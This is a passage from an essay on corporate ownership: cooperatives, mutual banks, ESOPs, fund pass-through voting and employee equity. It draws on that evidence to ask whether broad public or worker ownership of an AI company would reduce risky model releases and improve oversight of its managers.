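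In *The Myth of Mondragón* (1996), the anthropologist Sharryn Kasmir compared a Mondragon cooperative with a nearby private firm and found little sign that the cooperative's manual workers felt more involved in running their firm. Many people who work for Mondragon also have no vote, since employees of its foreign subsidiaries are generally not members.

Mondragon's owners therefore decide more than almost any others discussed so far, including how to split the money and who sits on the council, but they do not design products or approve each new model of lift. At an AI company with the same structure, staff could dismiss a council that had released an unsafe AI model, but perhaps not until two years later.

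### How many owners vote

Workers who vote at Mondragon are deciding about their own wages and workplace. Customers of a cooperative have much less at stake, and far fewer of them vote. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a research group, reported in 2016 that at 72% of US electric cooperatives, fewer than a tenth of members voted in board elections. Turnout is this low even though the boards set rates for rural households that, in most places, cannot switch to another supplier.

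Credit unions, which are banks owned by their depositors, often hold no ballot. Under the standard bylaws for federally chartered credit unions, a committee nominates the candidates, and if there is only one for each seat, the chair can declare them elected. Members can force a contest with a petition signed by 1% of the membership or 500 members, whichever is fewer. Few credit unions publish their turnout, and when they do hold a ballot, commonly only a few per cent of members vote.

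Turnout is also low at Nationwide, the largest UK mutual, where fewer than one in ten of its roughly 16 million members voted at the annual meeting in the years around 2024. Members did not get a vote on the most important decision of that period, the £2.9 billion purchase of the bank Virgin Money in 2024. Nationwide's board took the view that the law did not require their approval. Virgin Money's shareholders did vote on the sale, because they were giving up their shares.

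Small shareholders in listed companies seem more active, but their turnout is measured in shares, not people. Individual investors voted 28% of their shares in 2025, down from 30.1% in 2021, according to *ProxyPulse* (2025) by Broadridge, which processes most US shareholder ballots. Institutions voted 76.6% of theirs, down from 83%. Alon Brav, Matthew Cain and Jonathon Zytnick found in *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (2022) that people with larger stakes are more likely to vote, so the proportion of individuals who vote is well below 28%.

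Individual investors owned 6 billion more shares in 2026 than a year earlier and voted 2 billion more, according to *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026). Most of the new shares therefore did not add to the votes.

We would expect low turnout from the earlier arithmetic of free riding, and it does not prove that members are unhappy or powerless. A member who is content with her electricity bill may reasonably stay at home and rely on others to object if something goes badly wrong, but this only works if somebody organises the objection.

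### REI's rejected candidates

In May 2025, members of REI, a US retailer of outdoor equipment, rejected the board's picks for new directors. REI is the country's largest consumer cooperative, with 25 million members. Any member can apply to be a candidate, but since the early 2000s only people the current board approves have appeared on the ballot (Sanford 2025, *REI Co-op members reject company board picks after union campaign*). There is normally one candidate per seat, and members can either vote for that person or withhold their vote.

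Unions had been organising REI's shops since 2022, and by 2025 they represented workers at 11 of them but had not won a contract. They proposed two candidates for the board, Tefere Gebre of Greenpeace USA and the Seattle climate campaigner Shemona Moreno. More than 10,000 members supported the nominations, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *REI Co-op Members Back Workers, Reject Board-Imposed Candidate Slate* (2025), but the board left both candidates off the ballot. At a federal credit union, 500 signatures would have been enough to put them on the ballot.

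The unions then asked members to withhold their votes from all three of the board's candidates, and all three lost. REI (2025) announced the result without giving numbers. The unions counted more than 115,000 people who voted through a link on their website. In 2019, the last time REI published a total, about 65,500 people voted.

Even 115,000 is less than half a per cent of 25 million. Only active members can vote, so the true turnout was somewhat higher, but it was still low enough for a tiny part of the membership to remove two sitting directors and reject a third candidate.

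The campaign differed from an ordinary election in several ways. The unions had staff, money and a grievance that affected their members' pay, so they had good reason to do the campaigning that individual customers leave to each other. They gave people a simple instruction and a link. REI had also annoyed many of its customers by endorsing Doug Burgum, Donald Trump's choice for interior secretary, who supports drilling on public land. This gave members who did not care about union contracts a reason to vote against the board. REI withdrew the endorsement in April, while the election was still attracting attention.

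REI's members could reject the board's candidates but not choose replacements. Under the bylaws, the seats stayed vacant until the remaining directors filled them. In July 2025 REI did agree with the unions on a structure for national bargaining, as Shop Eat Surf Outdoor's *REI Co-op Adds Board Members and Shares Union Talk Update* reports. The members' vote probably helped, although the company was also facing strikes and a complaint from the federal labour board.

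A public fund for AI shares could work in much the same way, with most citizens ignoring it until an organisation with a strong interest mobilised them. That organisation might be a union, a safety group, or an AI company that wanted friendlier directors. A company with a chatbot on millions of phones could easily send people a link.

### What happens when funds pass votes through

Most people who own shares hold them through a fund, whose managers have traditionally cast the votes. Several large managers now offer pass-through voting. Randall reports that Broadridge counted more than 900 funds offering it in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier, and that more than 400,000 people had enrolled.

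Vanguard runs the largest scheme for individual investors. In February 2026, it put the number of people eligible at 22 million (Vanguard, 2026). In September, it reported that 507,000 had taken part, about 2.3% of those eligible, up from 82,000 people the year before (Vanguard, 2026).

The increase came almost entirely from offering the choice to more people. In 2025, participants held about $9 billion of the $264 billion eligible, or 3.4%, according to Vanguard (2025). In 2026 they held $151 billion of about $4 trillion, or 3.8%. Some of that money belongs to workplace pension plans whose sponsors chose a policy on behalf of all members.

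Vanguard investors can pick a general voting policy once, and Vanguard applies it to their share of the fund's votes, so they do not have to vote on each company or proposal. Measured by assets, 38% of those who chose in 2026 picked a policy of voting with each company's board, 28% the fund's own policy, 22% a policy that stresses shareholder wealth, and 12% one that stresses environmental and social concerns. The owners of about two-thirds of this money therefore chose to follow company boards or the fund's managers.

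BlackRock, the other giant index fund manager, has offered voting choice since 2022, mainly to pension funds and similar clients. In the early years, clients with roughly a quarter of the eligible assets took it up. Pension funds have staff whose job includes thinking about votes, which probably explains much of the difference in take-up.

How a fund treats people who give no voting instructions matters more than whether it offers them a vote. Suppose a public fund held half of an AI company for 340 million citizens, and 2.3% of them gave instructions. If the fund left the other shares unvoted, citizens would cast about 1.2% of the company's possible votes. If it voted every share in proportion to the instructions it received, as the one-vote rule for private ESOPs allows, fewer than 8 million people would direct half of the company's votes. If it let a commission vote the uninstructed shares,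 the commission would cast almost all of the fund's votes.

None of these rules is obviously right. Proportional voting keeps the public's block together, but it gives great power to the few who take part, and their choices may depend on their age. In Vanguard's scheme, investors under 30 picked the environmental and social policy more than twice as often as those aged 62 to 80. A random sample of citizens, given time and expert advice, might represent the public better than volunteers.

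### When owners want the same things

Low turnout and weak nomination rights affect ordinary companies too, yet shareholders own most large firms and few are cooperatives. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann offered an explanation in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996). A firm deals with investors, workers, customers, suppliers and other groups, which he calls its patrons. Any of these groups could own the firm.

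Whichever group owns the firm bears the costs of ownership, which come from watching the managers, carrying the business's risks and reaching decisions together. The other groups deal with the firm through contracts, which bring their own costs, such as the high prices customers pay to a monopoly. Hansmann argues that the ownership arrangement with the lowest total of both kinds of cost tends to survive.

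Suppose investors could run an electricity supplier at an ownership cost of $2 million a year but would overcharge customers who had no other supplier, wasting another $10 million. If the customers owned it, meetings, elections and weaker oversight would cost them $5 million, and borrowing from investors would cost $1 million more. Customer ownership would cost $6 million in total and investor ownership $12 million, so the customers should own it. If several suppliers competed and the overcharging disappeared, investor ownership would cost only $2 million and would be the better choice.

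Owners can decide together much more easily when they want the same things. Most shareholders, whatever their other differences, want the company to be worth more. Members of an electric cooperative mostly want cheap and reliable power. Workers agree less easily, because one department's pay rise or new machine may come at another's expense. Hansmann observes that worker ownership is most common where the owners do similar work, as in law firms, taxi cooperatives and the plywood cooperatives of the American Northwest. Law partners have often divided profits equally or by seniority, which rewards effort poorly but avoids arguing every year over how to split them.

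Disagreement among members can do damage. A majority that cares only slightly can outvote a minority that cares a great deal, as in the earlier example of an accident that would harm 1% of the population. Members also spend time arguing and bargaining. And when most of them stop going to meetings, a small faction with unusual views may end up in charge.

The choices of Vanguard's investors give some support to the idea that shared aims make agreement easier. According to Vanguard (2025), 80% of people who held its environmental and social fund in 2025 picked the matching voting policy, while no policy won more than 35% among all participants. The fund's investors had already chosen it for its aims.

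Mondragon is a difficulty for Hansmann because engineers, cleaners and machinists all vote as equals there. Part of the explanation may be that Mondragon keeps divisive questions out of the general assembly. Members vote on a whole pay scale instead of on each other's wages, and the governing council shields managers from daily disputes. Cooperatives may also be rare for reasons unrelated to disagreement. Workers seldom have enough money to build a factory, and banks are often reluctant to lend to a firm whose owners put in little capital.

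### Speed, safety and price

A broadly owned AI company would have owners who want different things. Staff with shares gain from a successful release, and many of them joined to build the most capable model. Users want a good, cheap product. Citizens who rarely use AI may care mainly about accidents or their jobs, while others look forward to a dividend. Many people belong to more than one of these groups.

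Suppose staff, users and other citizens own a company, and each group has a third of the votes. The company can release its most powerful model now at a high price, hold that model back for six months of tests, or release a smaller and cheaper model now. The groups rank these options as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Powerful model now | Six months of tests | Cheap model |
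| Users | Cheap model | Powerful model now | Six months of tests |
| Other citizens | Six months of tests | Cheap model | Powerful model now |

Staff and users prefer releasing the powerful model to testing it, so release beats testing by two votes to one. Staff and other citizens prefer testing to the cheap model, but users and other citizens prefer the cheap model to releasing the powerful one. Each option loses to one of the others, so the owners could keep voting without ever reaching a decision.

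In practice, whoever sets the order of the votes, whether the chief executive or a fund's commission, can get any of the three outcomes from the same honest voters. If the owners first choose between release and testing, release wins and then loses to the cheap model. If they first choose between testing and the cheap model, testing wins and then loses to release. If they first choose between release and the cheap model, the cheap model wins and then loses to testing. The REI board's power also came from controlling the ballot, though REI's members could at least reject everyone on it.

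Hansmann's theory suggests that broad ownership would do an AI company considerable harm by making its decisions slow or erratic, but it does not show that the harm would be too great. He counts only the effects on people who deal with the firm and leaves out harm to everyone else, which is the main reason for wanting the public involved. Governments also make decisions for people who disagree far more than the members of a plywood cooperative do. They accept slow or erratic decisions because the alternative is to let a few people decide for everybody.

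The theory is more useful as a guide to what owners should vote on. Citizens who disagree about prices and the pace of AI development might still agree that a company should not release a model that has failed the company's safety tests. A law or company charter could add such a release to the few events that require a vote, which under ESOP law include mergers. But the company would decide what counted as failing, unless outsiders ran the tests. A ballot of millions of people would also take weeks, and voters would have to judge evidence that the company might want to keep secret.

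Electing directors would be more practical, because a board can meet within hours and read confidential results. Owners who disagree on many subjects can also elect someone for one shared purpose, such as a safety expert with the power to delay a release. For this to work, owners need the right to put their own candidates on the ballot, which REI's members had lost.

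## Whether broad owners take fewer risks

Directors who can delay a release will do so only if they, or the owners who elected them, would rather wait. Broad owners might want to wait because they would lose more than ordinary investors if the firm failed, or because they live among the people its products could hurt. Most of the evidence is about firm failure and comes from employees who own shares and customers who own banks.

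### What a worker-owner can lose

Suppose a firm can launch a product that has a 60% chance of doubling its share price and a 40% chance of bankrupting it. An investor who holds $50,000 of its shares would gain $10,000 on average. If those shares are a twentieth of her savings, she will probably want the firm to launch it.

A worker at the firm with the same $50,000 of shares would also lose his job in a bankruptcy. If he would lose $60,000 in pay while finding another, the launch would leave him $14,000 worse off on average. The investor can spread her money over hundreds of firms, but the worker has only one job. He would break even on average with $120,000 of shares, although he might still refuse to risk his wage and most of his savings on the same event.

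The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling made the best-known case against worker control in *Rights and Production Functions* (1979). They expected workers who ran a firm to care mainly about having enough cash to protect their wages and benefits. They also described a horizon problem, in which workers gain little from an investment that pays off after they leave.

Suppose a machine costs $100 per worker and returns $15 per worker each year for 20 years, or $300 in total. A worker who will leave in five years and cannot sell his stake gets back only $75, so he votes against it. A shareholder could sell after five years at a price that reflected the other 15 years of returns.

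How much this matters depends on the legal form of ownership. An ESOP member eventually collects the value of his shares, so if they are valued sensibly, he would be paid for much of the machine's remaining life. The problem should be worse in a cooperative whose departing members receive their capital account balance but no part of the firm's reserves.

### Employee shareholders in US listed firms

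Faleye, Mehrotra and Morck (2005), in *When Labor Has a Voice in Corporate Governance*, tested whether employee owners behave like this. They read the statements that 2,165 US listed firms filed before their annual meetings in 1995, leaving out investment funds, property trusts and firms with incomplete data. Employees owned at least 5% of the shares at 277 of these firms.

Faleye and his colleagues dropped 22 of the 277 firms because managers voted the employees' shares. They dropped another 29 because employees' stakes had reached 5% only after 1990. Troubled firms sometimes give employees shares in return for wage cuts, and the researchers wanted the effects of any such crisis to fade. That left 226 firms to compare with 1,888 in which employees owned less than 5% or nothing. The median employee stake among the 226 was 10.6%, and employees held 20% or more at only 30 of them.

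The table gives yearly averages for 1995 to 2001. The last column comes from regressions that compare firms in the same industry and allow for differences in size, debt, past profits, board structure and other large shareholders.

| Measure | Employees held 5% or more | Other firms | Gap after these adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, as a share of plant and equipment | 8.4% | 13.3% | 2.6 points lower |
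| Research spending, as a share of assets | 1.3% | 3.1% | No clear gap |
| Variability of the return on assets | 3.5% | 5.5% | 0.8 points lower |
| Growth in sales | 8.6% | 13.8% | 3.4 points lower |
| Growth in staff | 4.9% | 9.8% | 3.2 points lower |

Faleye and colleagues measured risk by the variability of profits, calculated as the standard deviation of each firm's return on assets over four years. The adjustments cut the gap from 2 points to 0.8, partly because the firms with employee owners were typically almost three times as large, and large firms tend to have steadier profits. The remaining gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on investment is weaker. If there were no real difference, an adjusted gap of at least 2.6 points would appear about 7% of the time, though the link was clearer when the researchers used the exact size of the employees' stake.

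The lower risk came from the firms with ESOPs. Where staff got shares only in other ways, such as profit-sharing or stock purchase plans, the difference in risk was too small to distinguish from zero. Workers can usually sell purchased shares much sooner than ESOP shares. An ESOP therefore ties more of their savings to the firm for longer, which may explain the difference.

#### Did the workers cause it?

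The National Center for Employee Ownership objected, in *Public Company Study Says Employee Ownership Hurts Performance*, that the study did not include an explanation of how workers could have caused these results. Employees of a listed company normally vote only on directors and auditors. Many do not vote, those who do rarely agree, and directors usually run unopposed.

Faleye and colleagues partly answered this by arguing that boards tend to look for consensus, so one director nominated by workers can have more influence than a single vote would give. Employees have also won a few open fights, as in 1998, when a union at the hotel company Marriott joined other investors to defeat a plan for dual-class shares. But it is hard to believe that workers with a tenth of the votes regularly stopped their firms from building factories.

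Alternatively, the managers may have become more cautious. A block of shares held by friendly owners makes a hostile takeover harder, and some companies created ESOPs for that purpose. Managers who feel safe in their jobs may avoid risky projects whatever their workers want. In that case the shares would still have reduced risk, but by weakening oversight of the managers.

NCEO also complained that airlines, steelmakers and banks were over-represented among firms with employee owners, and that the study did not control for industry. In fact, every regression included industry categories fine enough to separate airlines, metal producers and banks from other businesses.

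Selection is a more serious worry, because a mature company with steady profits and little reason to expand might be more likely to set up a share plan. In the late 1980s, investors already valued the firms with employee owners at 0.91 times the book value of their assets, compared with 1.49 times for the others. By 1995–2001 the figures were 1.02 and 1.43. Some of the firms had employee owners by the late 1980s, so the earlier gap may partly be an effect of ownership. Faleye and colleagues allowed for earlier valuations and profits and still found a gap, but past figures can't capture everything managers knew about their firms' prospects.

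A reform in Germany gives a cleaner test of worker control, though not of worker ownership. Small stock companies that incorporated after August 1994 no longer had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, while older ones still did. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared firms incorporated before and after the change, and NBER's *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* calls the results "relatively moderate". Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages, but firms that had them invested more in capital, which is the opposite of what the horizon problem predicts. These workers owned no shares, so their stake in the firm was their job, which modern equipment may have made more secure.

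### Stock, options and the staff of AI companies

The effect of ownership on risk also depends on what employees hold. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Suppose a share trades at $100, and a project would take it to $140 or $40 with equal chances. The average result is $90, a loss of $10, so anyone who owns the share should oppose the project. An employee with an option to buy at $100 would make $40 if the project succeeded and lose nothing if it failed, for an average gain of $20.

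Studies of US firms mostly suggest that broad ownership goes with less risk-taking. In *Non-Executive Employee Ownership and Corporate Risk*, Bova, Kolev and colleagues (2015) found that firms took less risk when ordinary employees held more stock. Earlier research had linked executives' stock to less risk and their options to more. The link between employees' stock and lower risk was stronger in firms that paid executives more in options. That may mean staff with stock push back when managers have reason to take risks, though Bova and colleagues could not fully rule out that safer firms give employees more stock.

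*Non-executive Employee Stock Options and Corporate Innovation* (2015), by Xin Chang and three co-authors, compared the value per employee of each firm's stock options for ordinary staff with the firm's patents (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2016). Firms with more valuable options produced more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Chang and his co-authors attributed this mainly to options encouraging risk-taking, because staff can pursue an idea that will probably fail without losing anything if it does. The effect was weaker where employees could free ride on each other's efforts.

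The evidence about cause is firmer for chief executives. Some pay plans fix the number of options for several years and others fix their value, so the size of an award can jump for reasons that have little to do with the firm's prospects. Using these jumps, Kelly Shue and Richard Townsend found that a 10% larger award raised the volatility of the firm's share price by 2.8% to 4.2%, according to the World Economic Forum's *One change to a CEO's pay package can make them take more* (2017). Most of the increase came from firms borrowing more.

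#### European banks

In *Executive and non-executive employee ownership and bank risk*, Lepetit, Tran and Tran (2023) studied the same question in European banks, whose failures can spread to the whole economy. An earlier version in Tran's *Three essays on bank board composition and effective corporate governance* (2021) covers 153 listed banks in 25 countries from 2005 to 2017. Executives owned 1.5% of the average bank and other employees owned 1.1%.

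One of their measures of risk was distance to default, which is roughly the number of standard deviations by which a bank's assets could fall before it could no longer cover its debts. The average was 3.9. An increase of 2.1 percentage points in ordinary employees' stake, which would roughly triple the average employee stake, went with a rise of about 1.0 in distance to default. That would be a large improvement in safety. The rise per percentage point was about four times as large for ordinary staff as for executives. Banks with more employee ownership also had fewer bad loans, which makes sense if staff who own shares are more careful about whom they lend to.

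To avoid confusing cause and effect, Tran predicted each bank's employee ownership from the age of its share plan and from how strongly people in its country value saving and patience. This helps if those factors affect risk only through ownership, but a bank that set up a share plan decades ago may have been cautious all along.

The effect of employee ownership also varied between banks and over time. It lowered risk less in banks with many staff, as we would expect if people leave the effort to others. Ordinary employees' shares had a larger effect where employees also had a representative on the board, while executives' shares reduced risk less in banks that also granted options. For most measures of risk, the effect disappeared during the financial crisis of 2008 to 2011, so employee ownership seems to have given banks little protection when they needed it most.

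#### What AI staff hold

The large listed companies that develop AI, such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, pay staff mainly in restricted stock units, which turn into shares once the employee has stayed for a set time and give much the same incentives as stock. Younger companies more often grant options, but an option behaves like a share once the share price has risen far above the price the employee pays to buy it. Suppose an early Anthropic employee had an option to buy a share for $1, and the company went public at $83 a share. The option would be worth $82, and if the share price halved, the option would lose about half its value.

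In *Can Employee Stock Options Contribute to Less Risk-Taking?* (2019), Billings, Moon and colleagues discuss theories in which people become more careful when most of their wealth is in options. AI staff with valuable, older equity might therefore act like Bova's cautious stockholders, while recent recruits with new options might be bolder.

There are two reasons to doubt this. The first is that leading AI researchers can find new jobs quickly. The worker in the first example opposed the launch because he would lose $60,000 if his firm failed, but a leading AI researcher would lose far less. In 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff within days of the company's crisis. An employee who would lose nothing by changing jobs would weigh the risk as an outside investor does, except that more of his wealth is at stake.

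The safe choice for the share price may not be the safe choice for the public. Investors value AI companies highly because they expect them to stay among the leaders. To an employee with $5 million of stock, holding back a model for six months may seem riskier than releasing it, because a rival could release a better one in the meantime. An employee of a steel company who wants steady profits will usually oppose a rushed expansion, but the same wish could lead an employee of an AI company to support a rushed release.

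### Banks and insurers without shareholders

In banking, the people who profit from a gamble often don't bear its losses. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, funded by $95 of deposits and $5 of its owners' money. It can make a loan that will leave it with either $110 or $85 of assets, with equal chances. The loan loses $2.50 on average. But shareholders get $15 if it works and nothing if it fails, or $7.50 on average, which is more than the $5 they have now. If it fails, the depositors lose $10, or the government does if it insures them.

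If the depositors also own the bank, as in a mutual, they have no reason to want the loan, because they would get both the profit and the loss. Deposit insurance weakens this argument because it protects a mutual's customers from losses too, and they may not be watching closely anyway. Mutuals still have weaker incentives to gamble, because their managers cannot receive stock options and their members cannot easily take the profits from a successful gamble out of the bank.

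The US savings and loan crisis tested the idea on a large scale. Savings and loans took deposits and made home loans, and some were mutuals while others had shareholders. More than 1,000 failed between 1986 and 1995, costing taxpayers about $124 billion. Benjamin Esty's *Organizational Form and Risk Taking in the Savings and Loan Industry* (1997) compared the two types during the 1980s and found that the shareholder-owned lenders had more variable profits. Mutuals that converted to shareholder ownership put more money into risky assets afterwards, and their profits became more variable. The conversions are more persuasive evidence than the comparison between types because they show the same lender before and after, but a manager who already planned to take more risk might have arranged the conversion to raise the money.

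Insurers show a similar pattern. In *Stock Versus Mutual Ownership Structures* (1993), Joan Lamm-Tennant and Laura Starks found that US insurers owned by shareholders had more variable claims than those owned by policyholders, and did more of their business in riskier types of insurance and riskier states.

Heiko Hesse and Martin Čihák of the International Monetary Fund made a broader comparison just before the crisis in *Cooperative Banks and Financial Stability* (2007), using data on more than 16,000 banks in 29 countries. Cooperative banks were less profitable than commercial banks and held less capital, but they were further from insolvency because their returns varied less. For example, a bank with capital of 8%, a return of 1% and a standard deviation of 1% can absorb a shock of nine standard deviations, while a cooperative with 7% capital, a return of 0.7% and a standard deviation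 of 0.5% can absorb one of more than fifteen.

Evidence from the 2008 crisis largely supports this. Johnston Birchall noted in *Resilience in a Downturn* (2013), a report for the International Labour Organization, that Europe's cooperative banks had about 20% of the market but only 7% of the industry's losses and write-downs between mid-2007 and early 2011. In the UK, ten building societies gave up mutual ownership from 1989 onward. None survives as an independent company, and the state took over two, Northern Rock and Bradford & Bingley, during the crisis. Some that stayed mutual also got into trouble, including the Dunfermline, Scotland's largest, which failed in 2009 after lending to commercial property developers.

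Cooperatives seem to do worst when their owners are far from the decisions. US credit unions mostly make ordinary loans to their members, and they came through the financial crisis fairly well. But they also owned wholesale cooperatives, called corporate credit unions, which invested the local credit unions' spare cash. Five of these failed in 2009 and 2010 because they had bought mortgage securities, leaving regulators to deal with a portfolio with a face value of about $50 billion. Members of local credit unions owned the corporate ones only indirectly, and probably few had heard of the institution that lost the money. Citizens would be in much the same position if a public fund held their AI shares.

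In the UK, the Co-operative Bank belonged to a consumer group with millions of members. In 2013 it needed £1.5 billion of extra capital, largely because of property loans it had taken on by merging with a building society. Investors, including hedge funds, put in money and took most of the ownership. A mutual AI developer would have similar trouble raising capital from the start. A mutual cannot sell ordinary shares to outsiders, so it grows mainly out of its own profits or by borrowing. This is probably one reason mutuals take fewer risks, and a mutual developer would find it almost impossible to buy computing power on Anthropic's scale.

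### When the harm falls outside the firm

All of the evidence so far measures danger to the firm itself, through the variability of its profits or its chance of going bankrupt. It doesn't measure external harm, which is damage to people other than the firm's owners, workers and customers. The danger a firm faces is often a poor guide to the external harm it causes. A factory can pour waste into a river for decades while earning steady profits, and a company that spends all its money on a failed video game can ruin its owners without hurting anyone else.

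In the earlier example of a $1 trillion AI company, $10 billion of extra testing would cut the chance of a $17 trillion accident by one in a thousand. If the accident would also bankrupt the company, the testing would save the owners $1 billion on average, so owners who cared only about the company's value would refuse to pay $10 billion for it.

Worker-owners would also consider their jobs. If a bankruptcy cost each of 5,000 staff $200,000, they would lose $1 billion in total. Lowering the chance of bankruptcy by one in a thousand would be worth $1 million to them, far too little to change the decision. The caution that Faleye and the banking researchers measured would therefore stop few accidents of this kind, because almost all of the $17 trillion falls on people the owners don't need to consider.

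#### Injuries at work

Workplace injuries are a middle case because they hurt employees but matter little to most shareholders. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety*, found that firms which gave options to ordinary staff had fewer injuries. To test whether the options caused the difference, they used a mid-2000s accounting rule that made companies count options as an expense and led many to grant fewer. They think options persuade experienced staff to stay and look out for one another, since the effect was larger in firms where workers changed jobs often.

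Options carry no vote until the holder uses them to buy shares, so this improvement did not depend on a control right. The people who held the options were also the people who would get hurt, and their case shows that options do not always lead to more harm, even though they encourage financial risk.

Giving chief executives stock options has the opposite effect. *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* examines 1,916 US firms between 2000 and 2018. Firms broke safety and labour laws more often when their chief executives had stronger incentives to make the share price more volatile. A one-standard-deviation increase in this incentive went with 6.7% more violations, according to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*. These firms cut discretionary spending, including spending on safety, and gave workers more to do. The chief executive gains if the savings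 raise the share price, but other people are hurt in any accidents.

Palis and Kruse (2024), in *Establishments Which Adopt ESOPs Generally Become Safer Over Time*, compared injury records from 40,889 US workplaces with an ESOP and 212,044 without one. After allowing for industry, size, union membership and working hours, they found that workplaces with an ESOP had 0.44 to 0.66 fewer injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers. That is 9% to 13% of the overall average of 4.87, similar to the effect of a union. Among 374 companies that adopted an ESOP between 2016 and 2019, the rate fell significantly in the second year.

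Palis and Kruse call their results preliminary. Five large retailers, including Target and Walmart, account for 44% of the ESOP workplaces, so the results may partly reflect how those chains run their stores. The data also come from reports that employers file themselves, so a workplace could look safer than it is if workers with shares were more reluctant to report injuries. Chen and his colleagues tested for this in their own data and ruled out a fall in whistleblowing as the explanation.

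Employees seem less willing to speak up when others bear the harm. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal studied companies that had misstated their accounts. These companies gave ordinary staff more stock options during the misreporting, and those that gave the most were more likely to avoid a whistleblower complaint. The victims were mainly investors who bought shares at an inflated price, while staff with options gained as long as nobody found out. OpenAI's exit agreements gave former employees a similar reason to keep quiet.

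A large accident would harm an AI company's staff only as members of the public. They are therefore more like the employees who stayed silent about the accounts than like a shop worker who might fall off a ladder.

#### Pollution and broken laws

Pollution is the closest thing to external harm that researchers can measure in many firms. Kwok and colleagues' theory that small owners want less pollution has not been tested, but several studies look at firms with employee owners or worker directors.

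*From Employee-Owners to Environmental Champions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, is a co-author's account of one such study, which compared US listed companies with and without employee share plans. It found a strong link between the plans and a better environmental record on measures such as toxic emissions and carbon. Workers often live near the plant, which would give them a reason to object to its pollution. But the link may also arise because well-run companies are more likely both to share their stock and to control their waste.

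Worker directors appear to affect what companies promise. Robert Scholz and Sigurt Vitols found in 2019 that German companies with stronger codetermination were more likely to set concrete targets for reducing pollution. French law has gradually extended worker representation to more companies. Cavaco, Crifo and Reberioux (2025), in *Board-level employee representation and corporate sustainability*, used this to show that worker directors make a firm more likely to tie executives' pay to social and environmental goals, especially when one sits on the pay committee. Companies with such pay schemes then scored higher for social responsibility. These scores partly reflect policies and reporting, though, so a higher score does not always mean less pollution.

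Volkswagen is a counterexample. Workers fill half of the seats on its supervisory board, and the German state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of the votes. In 2015, US regulators revealed that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and on the road some of them emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. No public finding shows that the worker directors or the state's representatives knew. Wilkins and Tucker credited these public owners with limiting the movement of jobs abroad, but they were much better placed to notice a factory closing than to notice the software.

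Customers who own a firm can also accept harm to their neighbours. US electric cooperatives have long relied more heavily on coal than the country's power suppliers as a whole. In 2024 their national association sued to overturn a federal limit on carbon emissions from power plants, arguing that it would make electricity less reliable and more expensive. The cooperatives' boards are probably representing their members well, since the members pay the electricity bills but share the effects of the carbon with everybody else.

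Owners who do care about a harm may be able to reduce it without confronting managers. Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026), in *Influence without Activism*, found that firms cut their carbon emissions when environmentally minded public pension funds owned more of their shares. The funds did not make more shareholder proposals or vote more often against directors, so managers may have tried to give their owners what they wanted. These funds had a known position on the environment, but managers would have to guess what an AI fund wanted if its charter listed both public safety and financial solvency.

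#### How far this carries to AI

The findings on injuries apply best to harms that AI staff would suffer themselves, which are a small part of what people worry about. The findings on mutuals apply to users, who might refuse to let a company they owned sell their private conversations or design a chatbot to be addictive. Neither staff nor users have a special reason to protect someone who never uses the product but is defrauded by someone who does. The evidence from electric cooperatives suggests that users would often choose the cheaper service.

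None of these studies covers a fund that holds shares for a whole population. Citizens' wages come from other employers, so they would not share the workers' reason for caution. A person who fears that AI will take her job might even want the fund to take bigger risks, because its dividends would be highest if that happened, when she would need them most.

Most large companies have injuries every year, so their owners can see whether a new rule has worked. A catastrophic accident with an AI system might have no smaller versions to learn from, and the owners would see good results every year until it happened. The banks in Tran's study had a mild form of this problem, because employee ownership was associated with lower risk until the crisis.

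Even a company whose owners were cautious for the right reasons could lose influence by growing slowly. In Faleye's study, the sales of firms with employee owners grew about 3.4 percentage points a year less than those of similar firms. At that rate, a rival that started at the same size would be more than a third larger after ten years. An AI company that fell behind this way might cause less harm itself, but its customers would have moved to companies with less careful owners.

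## Whether broad owners oversee managers better

Owners who want a careful company still have to find out what its managers are doing and stop them when they go wrong. Researchers judge how well owners do this by looking at fraud, manipulated profits, how much the company discloses, whether it survives, and whether anyone stopped bad decisions in time. These measures don't cover the safety of AI models, but managers who can hide a loss from owners can probably also hide a failed safety test.

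### Fraud, accounts and disclosure

The most direct evidence on fraud comes from China, where many listed companies set up employee share plans after the government issued guidelines for them in 2014. *Do non-executive employees matter in curbing corporate financial fraud?* (Wu, Cao and Zhang, 2023) compares the change in fraud at firms after they adopted a plan with the change over the same period at firms without one. For example, if fraud fell from 10% to 6% among adopters and from 10% to 9% among the rest, the estimated effect of the plans would be a reduction of three percentage points.

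Wu and her colleagues found that the plans significantly reduced fraud, and that the reduction came from shares held by ordinary staff, not those held by executives. It was larger in firms with weak governance and under plans that were bigger and covered more of the workforce.

Companies chose when to adopt a plan, however, and some may have done so while they were already cleaning up their management. The records also miss frauds that were never detected. Suppose 12 in every 100 firms commit fraud, with or without a plan. If regulators catch half of the frauds in ordinary firms but only a third where staff own shares and keep quiet, they will record six per 100 firms in the first group and four in the second. Wu and her colleagues tested for this problem and their result held. But the risk is real, since US firms that misstated their accounts had fewer whistleblower reports when they gave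 staff more stock options.

Studying companies' accounts directly avoids some of this difficulty. A company can raise this year's profit by booking doubtful sales early, or by cutting its research or advertising. Adwan, Alhaj-Ismail and Jelic (2022), in *Non-executive employee ownership and financial reporting quality*, scored 796 listed firms in 11 European countries on four signs of such behaviour between 2006 and 2017. They compared each firm with itself in other years and found that its accounts were more reliable when ordinary employees held more of its shares.

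The effect was small. Each extra percentage point of employee ownership went with an improvement of 0.016 on a scale with a range of 1, and employees held only 0.93% of the average firm. The method also cannot rule out a common cause, such as a new finance director who both improved the accounts and expanded the share plan.

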